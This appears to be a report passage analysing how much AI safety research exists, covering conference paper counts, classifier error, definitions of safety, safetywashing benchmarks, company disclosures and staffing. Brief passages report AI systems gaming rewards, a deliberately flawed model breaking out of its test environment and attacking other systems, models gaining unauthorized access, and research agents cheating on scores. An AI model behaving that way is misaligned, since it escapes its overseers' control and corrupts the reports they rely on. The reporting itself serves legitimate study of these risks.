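Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers at the ten conferences and 60% at the three. Most of that difference may come from how the classifiers separate red-teaming from adversarial robustness, which overlap because both involve attacks on models. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness together account for 25% of safety papers in both counts.

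Counting interpretability as safety research raises the totals considerably. Silva and Oduro count research as safety when it gives general insight into how models represent information or reason, even if it studies a tiny model that could not harm anyone. In 2025, interpretability and closely related work on monitoring made up 32.5% of their safety papers. Excluding those papers would lower safety's share of all papers that year from 6.4% to about 4.3%.

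There are reasonable arguments for both figures. Researchers who can see how a model reaches its answers may be able to detect deception or a dangerous goal, and many people work on interpretability for that reason. But the same knowledge can help developers make a model more capable, and 37% of all the safety abstracts Silva and Oduro counted describe no harm.

The subjects most closely connected with catastrophe are rare in both counts. Silva and Oduro assigned 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety papers they counted, to dangerous-capability evaluations, deception, control and biological risk. The same four subjects account for 101 papers, or 4.3% of the safety papers, at the three conferences. Part of the difference could be that the three-conference count includes 2026, its largest year, and that some of these subjects barely existed a few years ago. Another possible reason is that classifiers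 have more difficulty choosing among nineteen subjects than deciding whether a paper is about safety.

The mix of subjects has changed as the field has grown. Among Silva and Oduro's safety papers, the share on interpretability and monitoring fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while the share on attacking, constraining, training and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, a theoretical area, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Silva and Oduro say it has almost disappeared, but those percentages correspond to about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. Its share of safety papers at the conferences fell because other safety research grew.

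Figures for the early years are especially uncertain because they rest on so few papers. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's results, however, interpretability and monitoring already made up more than half of safety research in 2020. The two counts included only 26 and 34 safety papers from that year, so different decisions on ten papers could produce most of this disagreement.

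### What conference counts miss

In both counts, Silva and Oduro include only papers from a conference's main programme, not workshops, demonstrations or the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Excluding those tracks could matter a lot for safety, because new tests for dangerous capabilities are often benchmarks, and researchers may submit them there. This might be one reason such tests are so rare in the figures.

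The conference counts also leave out a large number of preprints. *The Guardrail*, a free website that collects AI safety research, downloads new papers from arXiv every day and uses a language model to sort them. Its creator built it because the volume of potentially relevant research had become "overwhelming" to follow by hand. This suggests much safety work enters the conference counts months late or never. But "potentially relevant" is a loose standard, and other AI research also produces huge numbers of preprints.

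Some research isn't ready to be a paper. Arb Research, which compiles a review of AI safety work, tries to include early ideas that are hard to explain or evaluate, but admits that it mostly captures problems on which people can already write papers. Conference counts will miss even more of this early work, since Arb looks for it and still misses most of it. Neither count includes reports or blog posts.

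Many of the safety papers at these conferences come from outside the organisations dedicated to safety. In the three-conference count, only about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers had a confirmed connection to an organisation or funder listed as active in safety. The share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed some connections, so these figures are too low, but the decline is large. The conference figures are therefore better evidence of how far safety has spread into mainstream machine learning than of how much research the dedicated organisations produce.

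Counting the missing work would raise safety's share only if safety research is more likely than other research to be missing. If researchers produce three more pieces of work elsewhere for every conference paper, whatever the subject, the share stays the same. If they produce three more per conference paper on safety but only one more per paper on other subjects, safety's share in 2025 rises from 6.1% to about 11.5%. Nobody has measured these ratios, so the second case is only an illustration, but its assumption is generous and safety's share is still only about one-ninth.

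The counts also exclude rejected papers, and the three machine learning conferences accept only 20% to 30% of submissions. If they accepted 25% of all submissions but only 20% of those on safety, safety would have made up about 7.6% of submissions in 2025, compared with 6.1% of accepted papers. If reviewers favoured safety papers, the share of submissions would be below 6.1%.

Conference counts also lag behind the research. ICLR takes submissions in the autumn of the previous year, so many of the papers in the 2026 figure describe work from 2025. If interest in safety has risen or fallen sharply during 2026, most of the change will not appear until the 2027 conferences.

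ETO's count fills some of these gaps by including preprints and journal articles, but it can't include research that isn't public. ETO notes that companies and militaries may never write up some of their work, even internally, and that it can't tell how much of this research exists. Leaving it out could make safety's share look too high or too low. A company might keep a new training method secret to protect its advantage over competitors, or a safety test secret because the results would help someone misuse its model.

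## Why the counts differ

Toner and Acharya, researchers at the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, called AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022). Anyone who counts safety papers needs written rules for what qualifies, and different rules select different papers.

ETO counts research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. If developers don't state what a system is for, ETO assumes they don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. A credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates by race therefore has a safety problem, even if its specification doesn't prohibit discrimination. Side effects count only if they follow directly from what the system does, so ETO excludes an article on how AI might eventually destabilize some types of government.

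Silva and Oduro use the narrow definition, which centres on highly capable systems and dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. They assign each paper to only one of four classes, so a paper about both safety and fairness can't count towards both.

### Five papers under two definitions

The table applies each set of rules to five invented but typical papers.

| Paper | ETO | Silva and Oduro |
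|---|---|---|
| A method that helps an image classifier resist altered photographs | Safety (robustness) | Reliability |
| An algorithm that makes loan decisions fairer | Safety (bias) | Ethics |
| A way to train a reward model, which learns to predict the answers people prefer | Safety (alignment) | Safety, if alignment is a main goal |
| A sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into simpler features | Safety (explainability) | Safety (interpretability) |
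| A method for training a model without exposing personal data | Usually not safety | Ethics |

Four of the five papers count as safety research under ETO's rules, and two count under Silva and Oduro's. Neither set of rules would normally include the privacy paper, but *AI safety*, an earlier count by Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), would have included it because they treated privacy as part of technical safety.

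Small changes to a paper can move it from one class to another. Silva and Oduro count an attack on an image classifier as reliability research, but an attack on a language model as safety research. They class an explanation written for a rejected loan applicant as ethics, and an explanation of how a tiny experimental model stores information as safety.

The broad definition may leave out some work that the narrow one includes. ETO excludes research agendas and is less likely to count work on public policy, whereas Silva and Oduro have safety categories for policy and forecasting. A paper on how governments could restrain a dangerous system might therefore appear only in the narrow count.

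The meaning of "safety research" has also changed. In 2022, Toner and Acharya looked for groups of papers that cite one another and found eight groups relevant to safety, with 15,197 papers. About 40% of these papers were in groups on robustness, mostly about inputs designed to fool a model, such as subtly altered photographs. Much of that work would count as reliability under Silva and Oduro's rules.

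Two studies classified many of the same papers differently, which shows how much the rules matter. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used 216 keywords and then a language model to find safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers to their own data. Of the 1,882 papers the earlier study classed as safety, the first stage of Silva and Oduro's classification put only 27% in safety, with 31% in reliability and explainability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics. The classifications matched much more often for ethics papers (81%).

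Definitions explain only part of this disagreement. Silva and Oduro say many of the papers they moved to general machine learning use safety terms in a different sense. In reinforcement learning, for example, a "conservative" method may be one that avoids overestimating rewards.

But the overall shares are very similar. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords, or 2.8% of the 102,329 they collected. Silva and Oduro's figure is 3.1%. The two studies cover somewhat different conferences and years, so the match is partly luck. Two counts can also produce nearly the same share even if most of the papers they classify as safety research are different.

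### Why the broad definition gives the lower share

ETO's *AI safety* uses a broader definition of safety than Silva and Oduro do, and it estimates 56,000 safety articles, roughly 26 times as many as they found over a similar period. But it also divides by a total about 27 times as large, because it counts the whole AI literature rather than ten selective conferences, so both shares come to about 3%. The conference figure of 6.4% is higher because it is for 2025 alone.

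Besides applied work in fields such as medicine, ETO's total includes research that uses AI for safety problems in other areas, such as preventing crime or detecting intruders on a computer network. ETO doesn't count this research as AI safety, so it adds to the total but not to the number of safety papers.

We can estimate the share of conference papers that would count as safety under the broad definition. Silva and Oduro found 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, most of which ETO would count as safety. Adding them to the 2,182 safety papers gives 3,960, or 5.7% of all papers. That is nearly double the narrow share, even without the papers on reliability.

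### From 0.04% to 9.2% in the same papers

Even within one collection of papers, the share that is about safety depends on which categories someone includes. The shares below all come from the 69,290 papers that Silva and Oduro examined.

| What counts | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Control of untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biological risk | 28 | 0.04% |
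| All safety except interpretability and monitoring | 1,403 | 2.0% |
| All safety | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Safety plus fairness and discrimination | 3,960 | 5.7% |
| Safety plus all of ethics | 6,408 | 9.2% |

The largest figure is 229 times the smallest, so someone could truthfully use this dataset to claim either that almost nobody at these conferences studies catastrophic risk or that nearly one paper in ten is about protecting people from AI.

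The smallest figure is probably too low, because the tally counts each paper only under its main subject. A red-teaming paper that also tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would be missing from that figure. But even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be only 0.4% of all papers.

### How a classifier distorts a small share

Suppose that 2% of 10,000 papers are about safety. A classifier catches 80% of the safety papers and wrongly includes 1% of the others. It finds 160 of the 200 safety papers, but it also adds 98 of the 9,800 other papers. The measured share is:

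(0.02 × 0.80) + (0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0258, or about 2.6%

The result is too high, even though the classifier missed a fifth of the safety papers, because the classifier also wrongly counted 1% of the other papers as safety papers. There are 49 other papers for every safety paper, so these errors make up 38% of the papers it counted.

The same classifier makes the opposite error when safety papers are more common.

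| | True share 2% | True share 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers among 10,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Safety papers found | 160 | 640 |
| Other papers wrongly included | 98 | 92 |
| Measured share | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| Wrong papers among those counted | 38% | 13% |

In this example the true share quadruples but the measured share less than triples, so constant error rates can hide part of a real increase.

In its test, ETO's classifier caught 80% of the safety papers, as in the 2% example, but a smaller share of the papers it counted, 27%, were not about safety. If it performed equally well on the whole literature, a measured share of 2% would mean a true share of about 1.8%. But the 27% depends on how common safety research was among the test articles. If it was more common there than in the whole literature, more than 27% of the papers the classifier counts would be wrong, and the true share would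 be below 1.8%.

Earlier studies controlled these errors in other ways. Juric and colleagues adjusted their database searches until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. This limits the number of irrelevant papers, but it doesn't show how many relevant ones the searches missed. Juric and colleagues also left out some subjects, including verifiability, because they couldn't find search terms that worked well enough. Toner and Acharya read samples from each of their groups of papers, and judged 79% to 96% of the papers they read on robustness and interpretability relevant. But they warned that some work on teaching AI systems what people want might be in groups about ordinary reinforcement learning, which they didn't count.

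Classification errors can distort the smallest categories most. If a classifier wrongly assigned one in 1,000 of Silva and Oduro's papers to the four subjects most closely connected with catastrophe, it would add about 69 papers to the 28. People should read every paper in a category this small.

### What safety research should include

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a broad definition. They worry that if safety mainly means preventing human extinction, researchers who want safe systems for other reasons will feel excluded. They also worry that the public may misunderstand what the field does, and that people who doubt the predictions of extinction may resist safety measures in general. They would rather treat AI safety as a continuation of the engineering that made aircraft, medicines and computer networks safer.

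They support this with a review of 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, chosen from 2,783 search results. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data or corrupted images. But one of their three search terms for safety was "robust", which was bound to bring in many such papers. They also left out forum posts and most preprints, though they acknowledge that important safety work appears there. The review is good evidence that everyday safety engineering is an established field of research, but not that it makes up most of AI safety.

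Silva and Oduro object instead to what the narrow definition leaves out. They chose it because leading AI companies use it in their safety frameworks to decide which risks require action. Most of these frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not for racial discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover discrimination. Only 11% of the safety papers in their study mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities.

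This result comes partly from their own rules, which normally put social bias in language models under ethics. They acknowledge this and offer a check that doesn't depend on the classes. Of 254 papers on race, only three describe the racial harm in terms of safety. Several of the others found that toxicity filters or alignment training harm speakers of African American English. A company could therefore count its filter as safety work while a paper showing the filter's harm is counted as ethics.

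One defence of the narrow definition is that some dangers are much worse than others. Silva and Oduro quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. They reply that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that anti-Black racism has already been catastrophic for Black people.

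Another defence doesn't require ranking the harms. A government that sees a count of 56,000 safety articles might assume that plenty of people are working on how to stop a highly capable system from deceiving its developers, when very few of those articles may be about that. ETO itself warns that its figures may describe different research from what people with longer-term concerns have in mind.

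Supporters of a broad definition can answer that the same research often helps with both kinds of problem. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite adversarial robustness and corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. This argument is convincing for methods that would also work on a much more powerful system, but most studies of noisy data in small classifiers seem less likely to do much to prevent a catastrophe.

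Part of the dispute is about resources. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that attention to unlikely disasters takes talent and money away from work on harms that are already happening. The other side complains that ethics researchers ask for things like justice without specifying what an engineer should change in a model.

The conference data give the distraction argument only limited support. As safety grew, ethics kept a fairly steady share of all papers, and the number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. But Silva and Oduro report that the ethics share at the machine learning and language conferences alone fell to 4.2% in 2025. Paper counts can't show whether ethics research would have grown faster without competition from safety.

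The two groups mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were between authors from the same field. But 51% of authors with at least two papers in the data had used keywords from both fields, which means many researchers know something about both.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports an even wider separation. It classifies 95.4% of the safety and ethics papers it examined as "disengagement", defined as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields. The method can't show intent, because a language model scored the papers on how much they discussed or combined the two fields. An author writing about image recognition may leave out ethics because it is outside the paper's topic. The paper's case for cooperation is stronger, since both fields study transparency, reproducibility and weak governance,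 and could work on these problems together without agreeing about everything else.

Researchers can count papers without settling this dispute if they report safety, ethics and reliability separately. Readers can then add up whichever categories they care about.

### Research that serves both safety and capabilities

People who agree about which harms matter can still disagree about whether to count research that also makes models more useful, such as the many preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method is now standard practice, so counting every preprint on it would greatly inflate the total for safety, but excluding them all would leave out work that was about preventing harm.

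Under these definitions, whether a paper counts as safety research depends largely on the wording of its abstract. For example, two papers could present the same training method, one as a way to reduce harmful answers and the other as a way to raise benchmark scores. ETO is less likely to count a paper that relies on benchmark gains to show its value, and Silva and Oduro require safety to be a paper's main goal or one of several equal goals. The first paper would probably count under both definitions and the second under neither, even though developers could use the method in the same way.

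A paper counts as one full safety paper even if safety is only one of its two equal goals. Many such papers belong in the alignment training category, and without that category, safety's share over the six years would fall from 3.1% to 2.6%.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a test that doesn't depend on what researchers say about their work. They asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability.

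They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

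| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
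| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A company could improve its results on these by training a larger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. Scores on some other benchmarks got worse as capability rose, because more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

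The choice of measure can matter more than the subject being measured. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards correct answers, so it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a test of general knowledge. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

Safety training can't be the only reason both scores rise together. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, but Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. For these models the correlation was 69.7% on TruthfulQA and 64.2% on MT-Bench.

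A benchmark that tracks capability can still be useful for comparing two safety methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this, but say that researchers and companies often ignore such limits once a benchmark becomes popular. They criticize Google DeepMind for presenting results on one set of bias questions as a measure of safety, although the benchmark's creators had included those questions only for comparison.

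They also argue that if a problem shrinks as models become more capable, safety researchers should work on something else. That is sensible if the improvement arrives before the harm, but a flaw that could cause a disaster next year needs attention now, even if it would disappear in a few years.

We can't use these results to halve safety's share of papers. Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks rather than papers, and they left out research on transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks. Interpretability, the largest subject in both conference counts, is therefore mostly untested. Ren and colleagues suggest that capabilities research might be labeled as safety because it comes from a safety team, or because the label improves a company's image or helps win a grant. Their correlations don't show how often any of these happens.

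Later studies have used their argument without repeating the test on newer models. Silva and Oduro cite it as a reason to keep general gains in reliability out of their safety class. Roytburg and Miller cite it in connection with the use of benchmarks as a substitute for moral judgement. The correlations may have changed since 2024. Ren and colleagues suspected that the correlation had already changed for ANLI, a set of questions chosen because the best language models of the time got them wrong. ANLI may once have measured something separate from general ability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%.

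## What AI companies publish and commit to safety

The easiest evidence to collect about a company's safety research is what it publishes, even though the company chooses what to release.

### Safety's share of company publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classified 378 blog posts and papers by their titles alone. It covers OpenAI's posts from 2016 to 2025, Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and Google DeepMind's papers from 2023 onwards. A Gemini language model read each title and estimated the probability that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. A title counted as safety only if its safety probability rounded up to 1. A title rated 45% safety, 30% capabilities and 25% other didn't count, even though safety was its most likely subject.

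The author then fitted a curve for each company, showing how likely its publications were to be about safety at any given time. The results appear as charts, with no percentages in the text. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The author describes the fall at Anthropic as very robust, but adds in the version posted on a forum that even the 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap.

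The curves are based on few posts. OpenAI averaged about six a year, so reclassifying one would change its share for a typical year by 17 percentage points. At Anthropic, which had about 17 posts a year, it would change the share by 6 points.

The companies also publish different kinds of work. A paper in Google DeepMind's index may report a few people's specialist work, whereas a post on a company's website has to interest a wider audience. The author thinks the index gives a better idea than website posts of how researchers spend their time. But one reader pointed out that Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models, which lowers safety's share of the index.

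Another reader noticed that the analysis missed Anthropic's alignment blog, the only place many of its safety posts appear. Anthropic says it publishes some of its research there and some on another blog, run by the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. If its safety researchers increasingly used these blogs, safety's share of the posts on the main site could fall even while they published more overall.

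Secrecy causes a bigger problem. The first reader argued that the leading companies rarely publish research that would improve their best models, so nobody can tell from public data how much of their work on those models is about safety. The author had expected successful results to become public after about six months. Neither gave figures, but an invented example shows how much secrecy could matter. Suppose a company completes 100 research projects in a year, 20 of them on safety.

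| Safety projects published | Other projects published | Safety's share of publications |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 65% |
| 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 20% |
| 5 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 11% |

Safety is 20% of the company's research in every row. If the company moved from the first row to the second, it would appear to lose interest in safety, but the main change would be that it was more open about its other research. The author thinks something like this may explain the fall at Anthropic.

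### What companies have reason to study

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, studied which kinds of safety research the same three companies published. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and corrected it in September 2024 after a coding error had left out some papers. They searched the companies' websites and arXiv for papers from January 2022 to July 2024 about preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and found 80. They collected only safety papers, so their results don't show what share of the companies' research is about safety.

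They put each paper in one of 11 categories and considered whether work in that category would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. The categories include safety by design, which is the search for alternatives to current methods of building AI; unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model; and model organisms, which are AI systems that researchers deliberately make misbehave in order to study them.

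| Category | Papers | Incentives for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may help meet future rules |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows use in higher-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Limits on power-seeking could make AI agents less useful |
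| Honest AI | 3 | Reliable answers could open new markets |
| Safety by design | 2 | Unlikely to improve products soon |
| Unlearning | 2 | Could prevent damaging leaks of personal data |
| Model organisms | 1 | Could alarm the public or create legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Responsibility for failures is unclear |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Brings little publicity |

The top four categories contain 69 of the 80 papers, and companies have fairly clear commercial reasons to work on most of these categories, most obviously reinforcement learning from human feedback. The commercial reasons to work on interpretability are less clear. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's values and history rather than incentives shared by all three companies.

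Their account is hard to test by counting publications. Honest AI would be very valuable commercially, yet only three papers address it. Delaney and colleagues reply that companies may keep such work private because it would help competitors. That may be true, but it means that strong incentives could explain either many papers or few. They also think robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished, because it could show attackers how to get past a model's defences.

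A company can also do useful research for the wrong reasons. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company designing its own safety tests may make them too easy to pass. Outside work on testing would therefore still be valuable even if companies published a lot of it.

Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would gain little further reason to study model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. A later experiment at Anthropic goes against the prediction about model organisms. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 flawed tasks, most or all of which allowed it to earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic published this after its ordinary models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, so it had a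 strong reason to show that it understood the problem. But Delaney and colleagues had allowed for Anthropic as a possible exception, and one experiment there is weak evidence about other companies.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power researchers need to train models and run experiments on them.

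Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that share, according to six people familiar with its work. They also said that senior staff routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips. All six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 that month, less than a year after announcing it.

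OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%. One source told Kahn that it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the company could have kept it and still given alignment a tiny share of its total. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units a year by then, and its total doubled annually to reach 800 in the fourth year, 20 units a year would fall from 20% of the total to 2.5%. Five units a year would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

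Kahn's account covers only the first ten months of a four-year promise. OpenAI could in principle have given other teams the rest of what it promised later, but it published no method of calculation, so outsiders could not check.

OpenAI moved the remaining members of the team into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that the company preferred this to keeping them separate, though he thought critics had good reason for doubt. Safety researchers who work alongside model developers may have more influence on the models, but outsiders then cannot tell how much safety research the company does. The same problem arose in February 2026, when OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and gave the members other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

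Resignations are also a poor measure of total effort, because researchers who leave one company can continue their work at another. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner. He and Leike both went on to do alignment research at Anthropic.

### What companies have disclosed since

During the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI board member Zico Kolter said that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. That is more than half of the 373 that Glass.ai estimated for four companies combined, so companies and outsiders may count very different jobs as safety.

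Kolter's total includes the alignment team and people who build safeguards, test models, write rules for model behavior and carry out investigations. Much of this work is necessary for safety, but it isn't research. We can't tell from the total how many of the 200 are working on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

The same distinction applies to computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This figure measures something different from the 2023 promise, which was also 20%. Monitoring is part of operating a powerful model safely, and OpenAI could do more of it without doing any new alignment research. OpenAI has also said that it devotes much of its internal alignment effort to methods that can keep pace with more capable models, but that statement doesn't show how large the effort is.

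Starting in early April 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. Anthropic first described the change publicly on 31 August.

These engineers did mostly security engineering, such as restricting access to model weights (the trained parameters) and blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters. That can prevent serious harm, since a stolen model could be dangerous, but they shouldn't count as 150 extra safety researchers. Anthropic lists security and alignment as separate areas in its public safety goals.

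Decisions that delay a company's work may be better evidence of its commitment to safety than job titles, though they would not appear in a count of safety papers or staff. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a new model after finding that the model had learned to game its rewards. In April, it stopped all changes to its production training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems that included cheating and broken instructions. It kept the flagged tasks out of training until staff had fixed them.

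This account comes from Anthropic itself, and it includes failures. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks, and the company had paid too little attention to tests run by other organisations, where the unauthorized access happened. Better training tasks also produce better models, so safety was not the only benefit of the month's work.

None of these disclosures gives the share of a company's budget or computing power that goes to safety research, so they can't show how close any company is to the one-third of research spending that Bengio and his co-authors recommended.

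### When AI does the research

Even complete staff lists may soon be a poorer guide to how much safety research a company does. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, social bias and flattering users by agreeing with them.

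Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and tried it on the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and they couldn't train the model to copy a stronger one.

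The score was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that improved from 40% to 85% would close 45 of the 60 points between it and a perfect score, or 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each problem using a geometric mean, which favours methods that work on all of them. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another scores 60%, but one that closes 90% and 0% scores zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

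According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been working towards, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. More surprisingly, agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

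Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost $960, not counting the chips used for training. One researcher would earn $1,200 for eight hours.

Three people wrote this paper, and their agents proposed 1,601 methods. A headcount would record three researchers and a bibliometric study would record one paper, however many methods the agents proposed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who ran an earlier experiment of the same kind, wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers was holding alignment back. If agents can do more of the work, the shortage may shift to computing power, which the Superalignment team lacked. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become more important limits on AI research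 in general.

But the number of methods tried would be a poor substitute for headcount. For flattery, 98% of the proposals used the same published technique, so the agents were mostly refining a known idea. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

In another test, a weaker Claude model spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual alignment training. That comparison is generous, because the experiment targeted and measured only ten kinds of failure, while the usual training has to prevent many others.

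Automating research won't necessarily increase safety's share of it either, since companies can use the same agents to make models more capable. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get and some alignment failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days.

They also chose problems that benchmarks can measure. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well. Much alignment research deals with harder questions that have no such benchmark. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that agents could produce convincing research on these questions with serious errors that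 neither people nor other agents notice. A company could then do far more alignment research and become more confident in a system that was still unsafe.

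## How many people and how much money

Company figures cover only part of the field. The whole field is harder to count because many people who work on AI safety are at organisations that don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* has the most detailed count and is the source of the estimate of 1,100 people. It lists organisations that work on AI safety, with each one's start date, research focus and estimated staff. The technical list has 70 organisations, and the 67 that were active in 2025 had about 604 full-time equivalents. The list for policy, governance and advocacy has 49 organisations, with about 500 full-time equivalents. Another version of the post gives 620 full-time equivalents for technical work, and 489 at 45 organisations for the rest.

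Figures for single organisations can be very inaccurate. The post lists 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought the team had more than 40. Another reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other, and the author agreed this was a mistake.

The post estimates that technical staff have grown by 21% a year and technical organisations by 24%, while non-technical staff and organisations have both grown by about 30%. These rates are less reliable than the totals because the author assumed that every organisation had its current number of staff from the day it opened. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. This makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing such work in 2015, compared with about 50 in the post, and the author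 accepted that 50 was too high.

Another problem with the 30% figure is that it comes from a straight line, which adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage growth falls as the field gets bigger. If the non-technical side had grown in a straight line from nothing in 2010 to 500 people in 2025, it would have added about 33 people a year, which by the end would be growth of only about 7%.

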